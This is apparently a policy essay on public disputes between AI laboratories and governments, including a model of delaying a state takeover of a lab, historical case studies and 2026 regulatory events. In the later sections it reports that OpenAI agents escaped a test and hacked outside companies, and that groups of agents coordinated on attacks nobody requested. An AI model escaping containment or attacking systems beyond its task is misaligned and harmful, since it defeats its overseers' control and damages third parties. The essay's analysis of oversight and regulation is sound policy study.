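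The best reply to the property argument is that a company can also misuse its rights. Ball accepted on EconTalk that Anthropic had in effect used a contract to set public policy, and he thought it should have refused to sell to the military until Congress passed a law on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Governments often limit property rights for good reasons, and investors in banks and drug companies can tolerate strict regulation because the rules are public and apply to everyone. The property argument is therefore strongest against sudden punishment of one company, and much weaker against a law that treats all laboratories alike and compensates owners for anything the state takes.

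A popular measure can set a precedent for an unpopular one. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, argues that Trump's purchases of shares in private companies made it easier for Senator Sanders to propose taking half of the AI industry. If a president seized one laboratory for good reasons, the next president would find it easier to justify seizing another.

### The value of waiting

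Waiting has value when a decision is hard to reverse and better information is on its way. A simple model shows how much. Suppose that AI will cause 100 points of harm if the danger is real, and none if it is not. A takeover would halve that harm but would do 15 points of harm of its own, whether or not the danger was real. If the government waits, it will learn whether the danger is real before it decides. But by then it will be too late to prevent a share *f* of the 50 points of harm that an immediate takeover could have prevented.

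If the chance of real danger is 20%, a takeover now has an expected loss of 25 points: 15 for the takeover itself and 10 for the 20% chance of 50 points of harm. Doing nothing has an expected loss of 20. If the government waits, it loses nothing when there is no danger. When there is danger, it loses 15 for the takeover, 50 for the harm it could never have prevented, and 50*f* for the delay. At a 20% chance of danger, the expected loss from waiting is therefore 13 + 10*f*.

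| Chance of real danger | Take over now | Never take over | Wait, then take over if the danger is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 25 | 20 | 13 + 10*f* |
| 50% | 40 | 50 | 32.5 + 25*f* |

If the danger is 20% likely, waiting always beats an immediate takeover. It also beats doing nothing if *f* is below 0.7. Above that level, a late takeover would prevent less than 15 points of harm, too little to justify it. If the danger is 50% likely, waiting beats acting now only if *f* is below 0.3, so a government can accept less delay when the danger is more likely.

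Fast progress weakens the case for delay because it raises *f*, the share of the opportunity to prevent harm that is lost by waiting. Suppose that opportunity disappears steadily over 30 months, and the government needs six months to learn whether the danger is real. Then *f* is 0.2, and at a 50% chance of danger, waiting loses 37.5 points, compared with 40 for acting now. If AI progresses twice as fast, the opportunity lasts only 15 months, so *f* rises to 0.4 and waiting loses 42.5 points. Faster progress may also make the warning signs appear sooner, which would offset part of this effect, but inspections, court cases and votes in Congress would still take about as long.

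The model also assumes that the warning is reliable. If it misses one real danger in five, the expected loss from waiting in the six-month example rises from 37.5 to 40, and waiting loses its advantage. A miss rate that high could easily occur, since the evidence would come largely from inside the laboratories. Anthropic's redactions to METR's report show how little of that evidence outsiders may see.

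The risk of abuse makes waiting more attractive. Suppose a takeover also carried a 5% chance of leading to a dictatorship as bad as the danger the takeover was meant to prevent. The expected harm from a takeover would rise from 15 to 20 points. At a 50% chance of danger, the government should then wait as long as *f* is below 0.4, instead of 0.3. Someone who thinks the risk of dictatorship is much higher might reject a takeover even after a clear warning.

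A little preparation can reduce the loss from waiting. In the example with faster progress, suppose that preparing in advance added 1 point to the loss but let the government learn the truth in three months instead of six. This would reduce *f* from 0.4 to 0.2, and the total loss from waiting, including the preparation, would be 38.5 points. Waiting would again be better than acting now. Even at a 20% chance of danger, the preparation would reduce the expected loss from 17 points to 16.

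Placing evaluators inside the laboratories would be a good way to prepare, because they could spot a danger months before outsiders. According to TBPN Digest's *Dean Ball* (2026), Ball has proposed overseeing AI laboratories as companies, much as regulators oversee banks. In an emergency he would use the Defense Production Act to give the government priority access to computing power, which would let it respond without seizing a company. Forethought says that safeguards against a coup must be in place before AI systems are good enough to help with one. A government that thinks it might need to take over a laboratory should therefore design those safeguards first.

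Preparation carries its own risk that officials will use emergency powers simply because they have them. Congress could reduce that risk by writing down in advance what evidence would justify a takeover, requiring a court or a vote of both chambers to confirm that evidence, and ending the state's control after a fixed period unless Congress renewed it.

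## How do public disputes between firms and governments affect policy?

Companies and governments usually try to settle their disagreements in private. Once one of them publishes a letter, talks to reporters or cuts off a service, more people gain a say in how the dispute ends. Political scientists have several theories about what happens next, but the best-known technology disputes from 2016 to 2025 only partly support them. In several of those cases, public pressure helped determine whether there would be a rule, while private talks determined much of what the rule required.

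### How publicity could change an outcome

The American political scientist E. E. Schattschneider compared politics to a street fight whose result depends on the crowd. The losing fighter has a reason to call in bystanders, who are unlikely to join both sides equally. In *Intensity, Visibility, Direction and Scope* (1957), an address he later developed into the book *The Semisovereign People* (1960), he argued that slight changes in a conflict's visibility or in the number of people involved can have great consequences. His theory predicts that the side losing in private will go public, and that the result will change as others join in. Disputes that ended the same way however many people joined would count against it. He also warned that a bigger conflict can absorb a smaller one. A company that publicises a contract dispute may find itself in a partisan fight it cannot control.

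Pepper Culpepper concluded that "business power goes down as political salience goes up", where salience is how much attention the public pays to an issue (quoted in Morgan and Ibsen, *Quiet Politics and the power of business*, 2021). In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), he studied the rules on hostile takeovers in France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands. Voters rarely pay attention to such rules, so politicians mostly leave them to managers, who have the expertise and the contacts. If he is right, firms should lose more often on issues that voters care about than on issues they ignore.

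A government may still need a particular company, however angry the public is. Culpepper (2021), in *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times*, gives the example of Hungary, which heavily taxed foreign banks after the financial crisis but kept making deals with German carmakers because its economy depended on them.

Public commitments can also prevent a deal that both sides would privately accept. Suppose an agency wants a laboratory to delay releasing a model. The agency would settle for 20 days or more, and the laboratory would agree to as many as 60, so any delay in between would suit both. If the head of the agency publicly promises a delay of at least 50 days, the laboratory may give in, which is a good reason for officials to make such promises. But if the laboratory's chief executive has already promised customers a delay of no more than 30 days, no agreement can satisfy both promises, and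 the talks will fail unless one of them publicly backs down.

Political scientists use the term "audience cost" for the political damage leaders suffer when they back down from a public threat. James Fearon applied the term to international crises in 1994. In a survey experiment published in 2007, Michael Tomz found that Americans thought worse of a president who threatened force and backed down than of one who never made the threat. Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard examined real crises and replied in 2011 that leaders usually avoid threats that leave them no way out. If audience costs matter in disputes with companies, public ultimatums should make a settlement harder to reach. Officials who drop their demands without political damage are evidence against this.

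Publicity can also bring in a court, a legislature or a foreign government whose aims differ from those of the officials who began the dispute. The result should then depend on who decides. But a company can sue or lobby without a publicity campaign, so a change of decision-maker is evidence for this theory only if publicity helped cause it.

### Apple and the FBI, 2016

After a terrorist attack killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, in December 2015, the FBI could not unlock an iPhone that one of the attackers had used. On 16 February 2016 a court ordered Apple to help by writing a version of the phone's software without some of its security features. Apple responded the same day with an open letter, *A Message to Our Customers* (2016), arguing that the software could unlock other phones too and that the FBI should have asked Congress for this power instead of relying on a law from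 1789. In a Pew Research Center poll that month, 51% of Americans said Apple should unlock the phone and 38% said it should not.

No court ever ruled on whether the order was lawful. On 21 March, the day before a hearing, prosecutors reported that an outside company had found a possible way into the phone. A week later, they said the FBI had unlocked it. The phone contained only information about the attacker's work and nothing about the plot, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Race to unlock San Bernardino shooter’s iPhone was delayed* (2018).

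Some FBI officials had wanted a court victory as well as the phone's contents. *A Special Inquiry Regarding the Accuracy of FBI Statements* (2018), by the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, reports that the head of one FBI unit knew a contractor had almost finished a method for unlocking such phones, and asked it in February to hurry. The head of the unit responsible for this phone had never checked with such contractors. When the method worked, he complained to the head of the first unit that the case against Apple could not go on. A senior official called the case the "poster child" for the FBI's wider campaign against encryption. The inspector general found no evidence that FBI leaders had misled Congress about what the bureau could do, and the FBI denied that the contractor's work had been late.

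Officials who want a public precedent may therefore try less hard to find a quiet solution. But the case also shows that they can easily back out of a public commitment. The FBI's director had told Congress that the bureau needed Apple's help, yet prosecutors dropped the demand as soon as the contractor's method gave them a respectable reason to do so. Apple's resistance delayed the outcome by five weeks, during which the contractor finished its work, but a legal challenge without an open letter might have caused the same delay.

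### Google and Project Maven, 2018

Google came under pressure from its own employees over Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. About 4,000 of them signed a petition against Google's part in it, according to Tom's Hardware, and several resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violates international norms.

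This fits Schattschneider's theory well, because people outside the contract joined the dispute and changed its result. But the Pentagon lost only a supplier. Palantir took over the work, and Maven has since grown into a $13 billion programme.

Google removed its pledge in February 2025, less than seven years after making it, when two of its executives wrote that "democracies should lead in AI development", as Fortune (2025) reported. In 2026 Google agreed to let the military use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". It went ahead even though close to 600 employees had signed a letter against the deal before it was announced. The number of signatures later reached about a thousand.

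In *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, Nolan (2026) explains why Google's staff had lost influence. Layoffs had made workers across the industry easier to replace. A former employee who had resigned over Project Maven said that Google had also closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made organising harder. Google's rivals had accepted similar terms, and the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing them.

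An internal ethics review may have achieved more than the 2026 letter. Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon programme on drone swarms after the review, according to company records that Bloomberg saw, though its official reason was a lack of resources.

### Facebook in Australia, 2021

Australia's government drafted a law to make Facebook and Google pay news publishers, under which an arbitrator could set the price if the platforms and publishers could not agree. On 18 February 2021 Facebook blocked all news in Australia. It also blocked the pages of health departments, emergency services and charities, which it said was a mistake. Prime Minister Scott Morrison called its behaviour arrogant and discussed the dispute with other national leaders.

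Five days later Facebook and the government reached a deal, and Parliament passed the law with amendments on 25 February. The amendments required the government to consider what a platform already paid publishers, and to give it a month's notice, before applying the law to it. Facebook restored news and signed contracts with several large publishers. The government did not apply the law to Facebook, and in March 2024 its parent company, Meta, announced that it would not renew the contracts.

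The blackout made the law politically difficult for the government to abandon, as the commitment theory would predict. But the amendments gave Facebook a way to avoid the law's strictest part. Voters could see whether Parliament had passed the law, but few would have followed the conditions for applying it. Canada still passed a similar law in 2023, and Meta responded by blocking news there too.

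### ChatGPT in Italy, 2023

On 30 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. It objected that OpenAI had no clear legal basis for training on that data and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company deferred to the government but thought it was following the law. Matteo Salvini, the deputy prime minister, called the order disproportionate.

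In April the authority published the changes OpenAI would have to make for the service to return. OpenAI explained more clearly how it used data, gave people a way to object to training on their data, and asked users to confirm their age. ChatGPT was back on 28 April. Both sides could claim success because the authority had asked for specific changes that OpenAI could make quickly.

The order also brought in other European data protection authorities, which set up a joint task force on ChatGPT in April but did not copy the ban. The Italian investigation continued after the settlement. In December 2024 the Italian authority fined OpenAI €15 million, and the company appealed.

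### California's AI safety bills, 2024 and 2025

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill on AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to have safety plans and a way to shut their models down, and allowed the state to sue them over catastrophic harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta publicly opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for changes and then said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, arguing that a bill aimed at the largest models would miss dangerous uses of smaller ones.

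Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice. Their June 2025 report recommended more transparency. Exactly a year after the veto, he signed SB 53, the state's transparency law. It has no shutdown requirement, and Anthropic supported it.

The veto gave companies a win in a loud public dispute, but it is probably weaker evidence against Culpepper than it seems. The dispute was loudest in the technology press, and most Californians had probably heard little about the bill. A dispute can get a lot of coverage without becoming an issue that decides votes. The companies' victory was also temporary, though they avoided the strictest duties.

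### How the disputes ended

| Dispute | Did the firm's position survive? | Did the rule change? | Did the relationship recover? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple and the FBI | Yes, because the FBI no longer needed Apple's help | No: the case set no precedent and Congress passed no law | Mostly: Apple went on answering ordinary warrants, but they still disagreed about encryption |
| Google and Maven | No: managers gave way to staff in 2018, then reversed course in 2025 | Google's own policy changed twice; the Pentagon's did not | Yes: Google now supplies classified networks |
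| Facebook in Australia | Partly: it won amendments | Yes: Parliament passed the law | For about three years, until Meta ended its payments |
| ChatGPT in Italy | Partly: the service returned with changes | The law stayed the same, but OpenAI's practices changed | Partly: the service continued, but a fine followed |
| California's AI bills | Yes in 2024, only partly in 2025 | Yes: a narrower law followed the veto | Largely: Anthropic backed the second bill |

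None of these disputes permanently ended dealings between the two sides. Large companies and governments usually still need each other after an argument. The Australian, Italian and Californian cases each ended in compromise after officials gave the company something specific it could accept.

### Why famous cases can mislead

Disputes often become public because private talks have failed, so public disputes tend to be harder to settle from the start. Suppose firms have 100 disputes with governments. They settle the 80 easy ones in private and get what they want in 60, or 75%. They take the other 20 to the press. They would have won four of these in private, but with publicity they win six, or 30%. An observer who compared 75% with 30% would conclude that publicity hurts firms, although in this example it helped them.

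Famous cases also probably make open conflict look more common and more important than it is. Reporters write about ultimatums and blackouts, while a company that quietly persuades an official to drop a demand may leave no public record.

The policy might also have come without the dispute. By the time Newsom signed SB 53, the EU had adopted similar duties, and the US Senate had voted 99–1 to drop a plan to block state AI laws. Either could have mattered more than the argument over SB 1047. Besides the San Bernardino phone, the government wanted Apple's help with one in a New York drug case, which received much less attention. It gave up there too, in April 2016, after someone supplied the passcode. This suggests that Apple did not need publicity to succeed, though the New York judge ruled against the government while the San Bernardino dispute was in the news.

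Records of what officials planned before a dispute became public would be better evidence, as would a set of similar disputes in which some stayed private for reasons unrelated to how hard they were to settle.

### Studies of many disputes

Researchers can avoid part of the problem with famous cases by choosing a set of proposals before finding out who lobbied on them. In *Interest group success in the European Union*, Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall (2015) studied 70 laws that the European Commission proposed between 2008 and 2010, with 112 disputed issues and 1,043 companies, campaign groups and other organisations. They interviewed Commission officials and placed each organisation's preferred result on a scale from 0 to 100. They counted an organisation as successful if the final law was closer to its preference than the rules that would have applied without the law.

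By this measure, 39% of business groups gained and 44% lost, while 65% of citizen groups gained and 12% lost. Business gained about 10 points on average on issues with little conflict among the organisations, and lost about 9 on issues with a lot. This supports Schattschneider's view that the outcome of a conflict depends on who joins it.

The figures make business look weaker than it was. Most of the proposals added regulation, so companies were defending the existing rules and had little to gain. On the typical issue, the final law was closer to what business wanted than to what citizen groups wanted. Companies may also have kept other proposals off the agenda. Dür and colleagues point out that a group can get the result it wanted without having caused it.

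The study found no clear link between success and the number of articles about a proposal in five newspapers. This does not necessarily count against Culpepper, because the main analysis estimated a single effect of media attention for all organisations. If publicity hurt companies and helped their opponents equally, the two effects would cancel out.

*Lobbying strategies and success* (De Bruycker and Beyers, 2018) examines outside lobbying, which means appealing to the public instead of going directly to officials. The paper draws on media coverage and more than 200 interviews about 78 EU proposals. Outside lobbying was as effective overall as direct contact. It worked when a group's position had popular support in the media debate and the group belonged to a coalition. De Bruycker (2016) likewise advises groups with unpopular positions to work behind the scenes. In a study of 125 EU cases,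 De Bruycker found that media attention helped lobbyists only if they managed to present their position as in the public interest.

These results come from ordinary EU lawmaking, in which many groups compete over a text for months or years. They may not apply to a government that gives one company a few days to obey an order.

Experimental evidence also suggests that bad publicity changes what voters want. In *Banklash*, Culpepper, Jung and Lee surveyed 27,673 people in six countries in 2020, about 17,500 of whom took part in the first experiment. Each read a mock news article based on real coverage, then answered questions about regulating banks. Those who read about a bank scandal supported regulation more than those who read about an ordinary non-bank company, by 13% to 17% of a standard deviation, or about a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. A flattering article about a bank had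 no clear effect, so good publicity may not undo the damage from bad publicity.

The effect was statistically clear in Australia, France, Germany and the United States, but not in Switzerland or Britain. A second experiment with different scandals gave similar results overall. Neither experiment measured whether legislators respond to such a small shift in opinion, but scandals seem to have influenced them in some cases. Congress quickly passed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act on company accounts in 2002, after frauds at Enron and WorldCom, although the Republican majority in the House had opposed it weeks earlier. Interviewed in *Can corporate scandals reinvigorate democracy?* (Grossmann 2026), Culpepper and Lee argue that scandals can often overcome the power of big business.

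A dispute between an AI laboratory and a government may divide people more evenly than a bank scandal does. Few people sympathise with a bank that cheated its customers, but many may side with a company that says, as Apple did, that it is protecting them from the state.

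## What did the public disputes of 2026 change?

By early December 2026, the year's public disputes had helped produce a voluntary accord and some new promises from laboratories, but no new federal AI law. Publicity was seldom the only possible cause of a change, because AI agents were also breaking into other companies' systems, an election was approaching, and some of the changes had begun before the disputes became public.

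### Anthropic and its rivals after the blacklisting

Anthropic lost its Pentagon business when it was blacklisted, but it gained customers from the publicity. Mint's *Anthropic’s standoff with the Pentagon shakes up AI talent race* reports that after Amodei refused the Pentagon's terms in February, Claude passed ChatGPT for the first time to become the most downloaded app in Apple's App Store. Most of these new users could have learned of the refusal only from the news, so publicity probably caused much of the rise. It is less clear how many stayed.

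OpenAI gained a classified contract with the Pentagon and lost some staff. Caitlin Kalinowski, who oversaw hardware in its robotics division, resigned over the deal. She wrote that autonomous weapons and surveillance of Americans "deserved more deliberation than they got". Max Schwarzer, a vice president of research, left for Anthropic at about the same time. His move is weaker evidence of the deal's effect, because he also wanted to return to hands-on research and work with former colleagues there.

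The publicity did not persuade the government to accept suppliers' limits. The Pentagon had adopted its policy against such limits weeks before Hegseth's public ultimatum, but the dispute may have helped the policy spread to other agencies, which received a similar order in June.

Other laboratories could now see how the government might punish a refusal. Google later accepted the Pentagon's terms, but it had dropped its pledge against weapons work a year before Anthropic's blacklisting. OpenAI must have been negotiating its own deal before Hegseth announced Anthropic's punishment. Anthropic's experience probably made it harder for a rival to refuse, but it was not the main reason Google and OpenAI agreed.

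Anthropic has also expanded its political connections, though much of this began before the dispute. The Daily Beast's *Trump's MAGA Stooge Slithers Into Controversial New Job* reported that the company had used Harrison Fields, a deputy press secretary in Trump's White House until August 2025, as a consultant. The article gives both 2024 and 2025 as the start of this work, either of which is before the blacklisting. Fields said he was not on Anthropic's staff and did not lobby for it. The company's quarterly lobbying spending had already risen from $180,000 in early 2024 to $1.1 million by the end of 2025.

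AI companies recruit from both parties. Dardari (2026) argues in *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* that such hires help the industry get lax regulation and lucrative contracts. A company with those aims would hire former officials even if it had never had a public dispute with a government.

Two of Anthropic's later steps may owe more to the dispute. On 3 April it registered AnthroPAC, a committee through which employees can fund candidates from either party. In October, *Anthropic is launching a 'presidential engagement' effort to advise candidates* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the company wanted to explain AI to every serious candidate in the 2028 election. Both steps would make sense for a company that had just learned how much harm one administration could do to it, but also for any large company that wanted new laws and saw elections coming.

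Relations with the White House began to improve in April. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark said the company was discussing Claude Mythos with officials, and Amodei visited the White House. Officials had an urgent reason to learn what Mythos could do to government software, which explains the improvement better than the Daily Beast's suggestion that Fields might have helped.

Some of Trump's supporters opposed reconciliation with Anthropic. PJ Media's *Anthropic Wants a Reset. Trump Should Think Twice* (2026) pointed to the former Biden officials on Anthropic's staff as evidence that the company was a political opponent. Hiring from one party can therefore hurt a laboratory when the other party takes power.

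The dispute also left Anthropic with a continuing legal risk. Before its November listing, the company warned investors that officials might impose similar measures again. The exclusion created this risk, but publicity may have prolonged it, because officials who have publicly called a company a danger to national security would find it embarrassing to drop the label. According to Basu, Anthropic also gave investors a larger warning, saying in its prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

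### The campaign for regulation

The laboratories also used publicity to ask for rules. On 4 June Anthropic became the first leading laboratory to call explicitly for a way to pause AI development worldwide. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a test and hacked at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. The employees' petition, *Pacing the Frontier*, followed soon afterwards. Altman said that OpenAI itself had helped to shape the petition's wording and that he had already discussed the need to slow down with White House officials, Axios reported.

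On 12 September, Amodei (2026) offered a plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and gave two reasons for slowing down. First, AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its own successors. Second, the Hugging Face break-in had shown that a large group of agents could work together on attacks nobody had asked for. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over the entire internet.

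Amodei's plan had three parts. Laboratories would let outside evaluators work inside them, and Anthropic promised to do this immediately. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and a limit on the pace of progress, with government help where the law made such agreements difficult. Democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Altman supported Amodei within hours, and Hassabis and Musk backed the general direction. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, noted that four laboratories that rarely agree had endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

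President Trump was unmoved. On 14 September he asked on social media when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". He also called the claim that AI would take over and destroy the world a "hoax", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). On 13 September, House Speaker Mike Johnson said Congress could not rush AI legislation.

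### Why Congress passed nothing

Congress was already interested in AI safety when Amodei published his September essay. At least five proposals were public by then.

| Proposal | Main sponsors | Public by | Main aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Act | Jay Obernolte (Republican), Lori Trahan (Democrat) | July | Audits that depend on a company's size, and a power to halt work that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk" |
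| AI Kill Switch Act | Ted Lieu (Democrat), Nathaniel Moran (Republican) | 23 July | Developers must be able to shut their systems down |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Bernie Sanders (independent), Greg Casar (Democrat) | 3 September | A permanent ban on superintelligence |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Josh Gottheimer (Democrat), Mike Lawler (Republican) | 9 September | Federal guidelines for tracking and controlling AI agents |
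| Senate safety bill | Ted Cruz (Republican), Amy Klobuchar (Democrat) | 10 September | Safety rules, including disclosure of incidents |

The July break-in prompted some of this work. Lieu and Moran introduced their bill two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and Gottheimer and Lawler cited the incident as a reason for theirs. The Senate bill was also gaining support before the essay, as Gold (2026) reported on 10 September in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*.

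The executives' statements may have increased the pressure for a vote. By 15 September, Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were asking congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026). The next day Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, tried to pass the AI Emergency Button Act, which would require a "kill switch" in advanced models. He asked for unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block, and Rand Paul of Kentucky objected. Paul feared that the rule would cover search engines and medical software, and proposed a committee to study the danger instead (Anews, *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026).

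Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, tried the same shortcut for his Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026 on 29 September, the day the six companies signed the White House accord. Ted Cruz of Texas objected, according to Warner's office (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*). One objection is weak evidence of how the whole Senate would have voted. Cruz was also negotiating his own bill with Klobuchar, so he may have opposed Warner's version without opposing all regulation.

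The accord gave Republicans a reason to postpone legislation, but it did not cause the deadlock between Cruz and Klobuchar. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported early that morning, before the signing, that their talks had already stalled. Cruz blamed a lack of agreement between the parties. Warner objected that the bill focused too much on reporting incidents after they had happened, according to The Straits Times' *'I'm not a doomer'*.

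The campaign also had little time. When Amodei published his essay in September, the House had one week left to act before it recessed until after the election on 3 November. It was away for at least six of the eleven weeks between the essay and the end of November. Many Republicans were also reluctant to regulate an industry that was driving investment and share prices, or preferred limited government.

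Agreement among the heads of the leading laboratories was not enough to get a quick law past a reluctant president and a divided Senate. Eleven weeks is too short to conclude that the campaign failed.

### What changed without a law

The White House accord came 17 days after Amodei's essay, so the campaign probably influenced its timing. Basu, however, describes the accord as Washington's response to a run of AI safety failures. Those failures would have pressured officials even if the executives had kept quiet. The executives had asked for rules that would bind everyone, but the president's accord was a set of promises. David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

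The White House also took steps in September to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed in his November essay. He had asked for cooperation with China shortly before Trump and President Xi Jinping met. But governments usually prepare agreements for such meetings well in advance, so his request is unlikely to have been the main cause.

The laboratories changed more than the law did. Anthropic began working with embedded evaluators, and OpenAI made a similar commitment. Mowshowitz welcomed both moves but noted that neither company had given evaluators the full access of an employee, partly because both have trade secrets to protect. OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, and Anthropic delayed its next model by at least six weeks.

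Public statements could have encouraged these delays, because a chief executive who calls for a slowdown looks insincere if the company speeds up. The companies also had private reasons to wait. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, reported that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic thought their strongest internal models were no longer safe to release, and that some wanted to stop training new ones. A sceptic could suspect that a company had missed its schedule and called the delay a safety measure, but evaluators with enough access could check whether this was true.

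Publicity may also help the laboratories coordinate. A private agreement to slow down could break antitrust law, but a company can announce its own plans and hope its rivals will match them. OpenAI complained in November that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories followed comparable standards. Rivals can learn some of this from a company's public promise, though they still need a way to check that the company keeps its promise.

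### The statements of 30 November

On 30 November the heads of several laboratories again called for limits. Amodei set out his five principles for legislation, and Hassabis endorsed the British prime minister's proposal for a global pact. That week Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI business, said there was "no path forward without regulation".

Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman published an OpenAI memo, *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They think people could lose control of even a perfectly aligned AI, one that reliably does what people intend, if it were far beyond human understanding. Altman said the limits could rise as safety measures and human abilities improved.

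The memo would also divide progress into stages, and a developer would have to show that its safeguards were good enough before passing each capability threshold. At the first threshold, the main question would be whether people could still monitor what the model was doing, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*.

OpenAI suggests setting these thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, with lower scores meaning better prediction. Perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the words (or parts of words) that actually came next. If a model gave two such words probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, the geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4.

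Developers can easily measure perplexity throughout training. But scores from different laboratories are comparable only if everyone uses the same test text and counts words in the same way. Two models with equal scores can also differ greatly at hacking, depending on their later training and the tools they have. Even small language models already beat people at predicting the next word, so perplexity alone cannot show how far a model exceeds human ability. OpenAI would use other tests alongside it.

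OpenAI promised to publish its perplexity scores over time, although they are commercially sensitive. The scores would give outsiders something to check, but the promise is voluntary and rivals do not have to do the same.

Congress could still act on part of what Amodei wants. According to The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'*, he supports three bills to tighten export controls on chips and other advanced technology, and lawmakers were negotiating to include them in a defence bill that must pass before the end of the year. If the bills pass, the safety campaign will deserve only part of the credit, because many members of Congress wanted tighter chip controls on China long before September.

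The Business Times also said the Democrats' victories in the midterms and growing public concern had made a safety law more likely. The victories had causes besides AI. An AP-NORC poll reported on 1 October found that only 17% of US adults approved of Trump's handling of the cost of living.

### Sacks's campaign against Anthropic

David Sacks began publicly questioning Anthropic's motives well before the Pentagon dispute. On a podcast in May 2025, he accepted that job losses and uncontrollable AI were legitimate worries, but said Anthropic exaggerated them to get headlines. He suspected "an agenda here that people should be concerned about", as quoted by Freedom Bunker. By October 2025 he was accusing the company of seeking regulatory capture, and he repeated the charge after both of Amodei's 2026 proposals for a regulator.

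Sacks's reply to the November essay was more specific. Anthropic had circulated sample legislation in Congress that defined a frontier model as one trained with at least 10^25 operations. Sacks said the leading models now use about 10^27, a hundred times as many, and that California and New York set their thresholds at 10^26 (his argument is reproduced in Hot Air). Anthropic's June framework included a revenue and research-budget test that would exempt nearly all start-ups, so Sacks's point is strong only if the sample legislation dropped that test.

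Conservative commentators repeated the charge. PJ Media wrote in April that Anthropic wanted restrictions that would help it and discourage competitors, and Hot Air argued in December that the outside auditors Amodei favours have close ties to his company. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reported a "chilly reception outside Anthropic" for the November proposals. That overstates the company's isolation, since OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft all called for common rules of some kind that week.

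The charge of self-interest probably did not decide what happened in Congress. Paul objected to Kennedy's bill because it was too broad, not because Anthropic might profit from it. Trump even made the opposite complaint, that strong regulation would bankrupt the leading laboratories, whereas Sacks thought it would protect them from competition. Sacks probably had more influence in private, as when he reportedly secured the clause against mandatory licences in Trump's June executive order.

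Some supporters of regulation distrust Anthropic for a related reason. Sacks contrasted the November essay with the "mercenary deeds" of Amodei's lobbyists. Charlie Bullock of LawAI has made much the same complaint, although he wants a strong law and Sacks fears a heavy regulator. Bullock proposed testing Anthropic by writing the bill that the essay describes and seeing whether the company publicly supports it.

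Others thought the proposals were too weak. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, said the waiting periods were "too fast" and would not stop progress from accelerating dramatically. Common Dreams reported that Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project warned that companies might carry on dangerously "but now with a stamp of approval". Representative Casar used the publicity around the essay to promote his own bill to ban superintelligence.

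By going public, Amodei drew in people with very different aims from his own. Some of them may help pass a law, but it could be stricter than the one he asked for. Criticism from both sides also makes it harder for Anthropic to defend a compromise, because one side will see it as regulatory capture and the other as too weak.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the July break-in at Hugging Face. The state alleges that OpenAI endangered the public and that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. Publicity helped make the suit possible, because OpenAI had disclosed the break-in and outside investigators had described it. But the state based its suit on the break-in, and could have sued without any campaign by AI executives.

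Courts can rule on a specific incident, but not on whether AI will threaten humanity in ten years. They can ask what OpenAI knew before July, which precautions it took and whether better ones would have prevented the attack. Lawyers can demand internal documents and question staff under oath. According to Basu, The New York Times reported on 29 September that OpenAI executives had dismissed safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If California can prove that in court, it will have a much easier time arguing that the attack was foreseeable.

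The state also has less need to discuss OpenAI's opinions. In the Pentagon case, the courts disagreed about whether the government had punished Anthropic for its speech. A company sued over a break-in could still claim retaliation, but it would first have to account for the break-in. An incident also makes a settlement easier to write, because the two sides can agree on specific security measures without agreeing about the future of AI.

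Such lawsuits could make companies less willing to disclose incidents. OpenAI's disclosure helped others understand the danger, but also gave a prosecutor evidence. Reporting duties such as those in SB 53 reduce this problem. Regulators can reduce it further by punishing concealment more severely than promptly reported mistakes.

### Public opinion

Most Americans already favoured AI safety rules before the disputes of 2026. Gallup surveyed 3,128 adults between 25 April and 5 May 2025 and asked them to choose between two policies. Eighty per cent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred to develop AI as quickly as possible with fewer rules.

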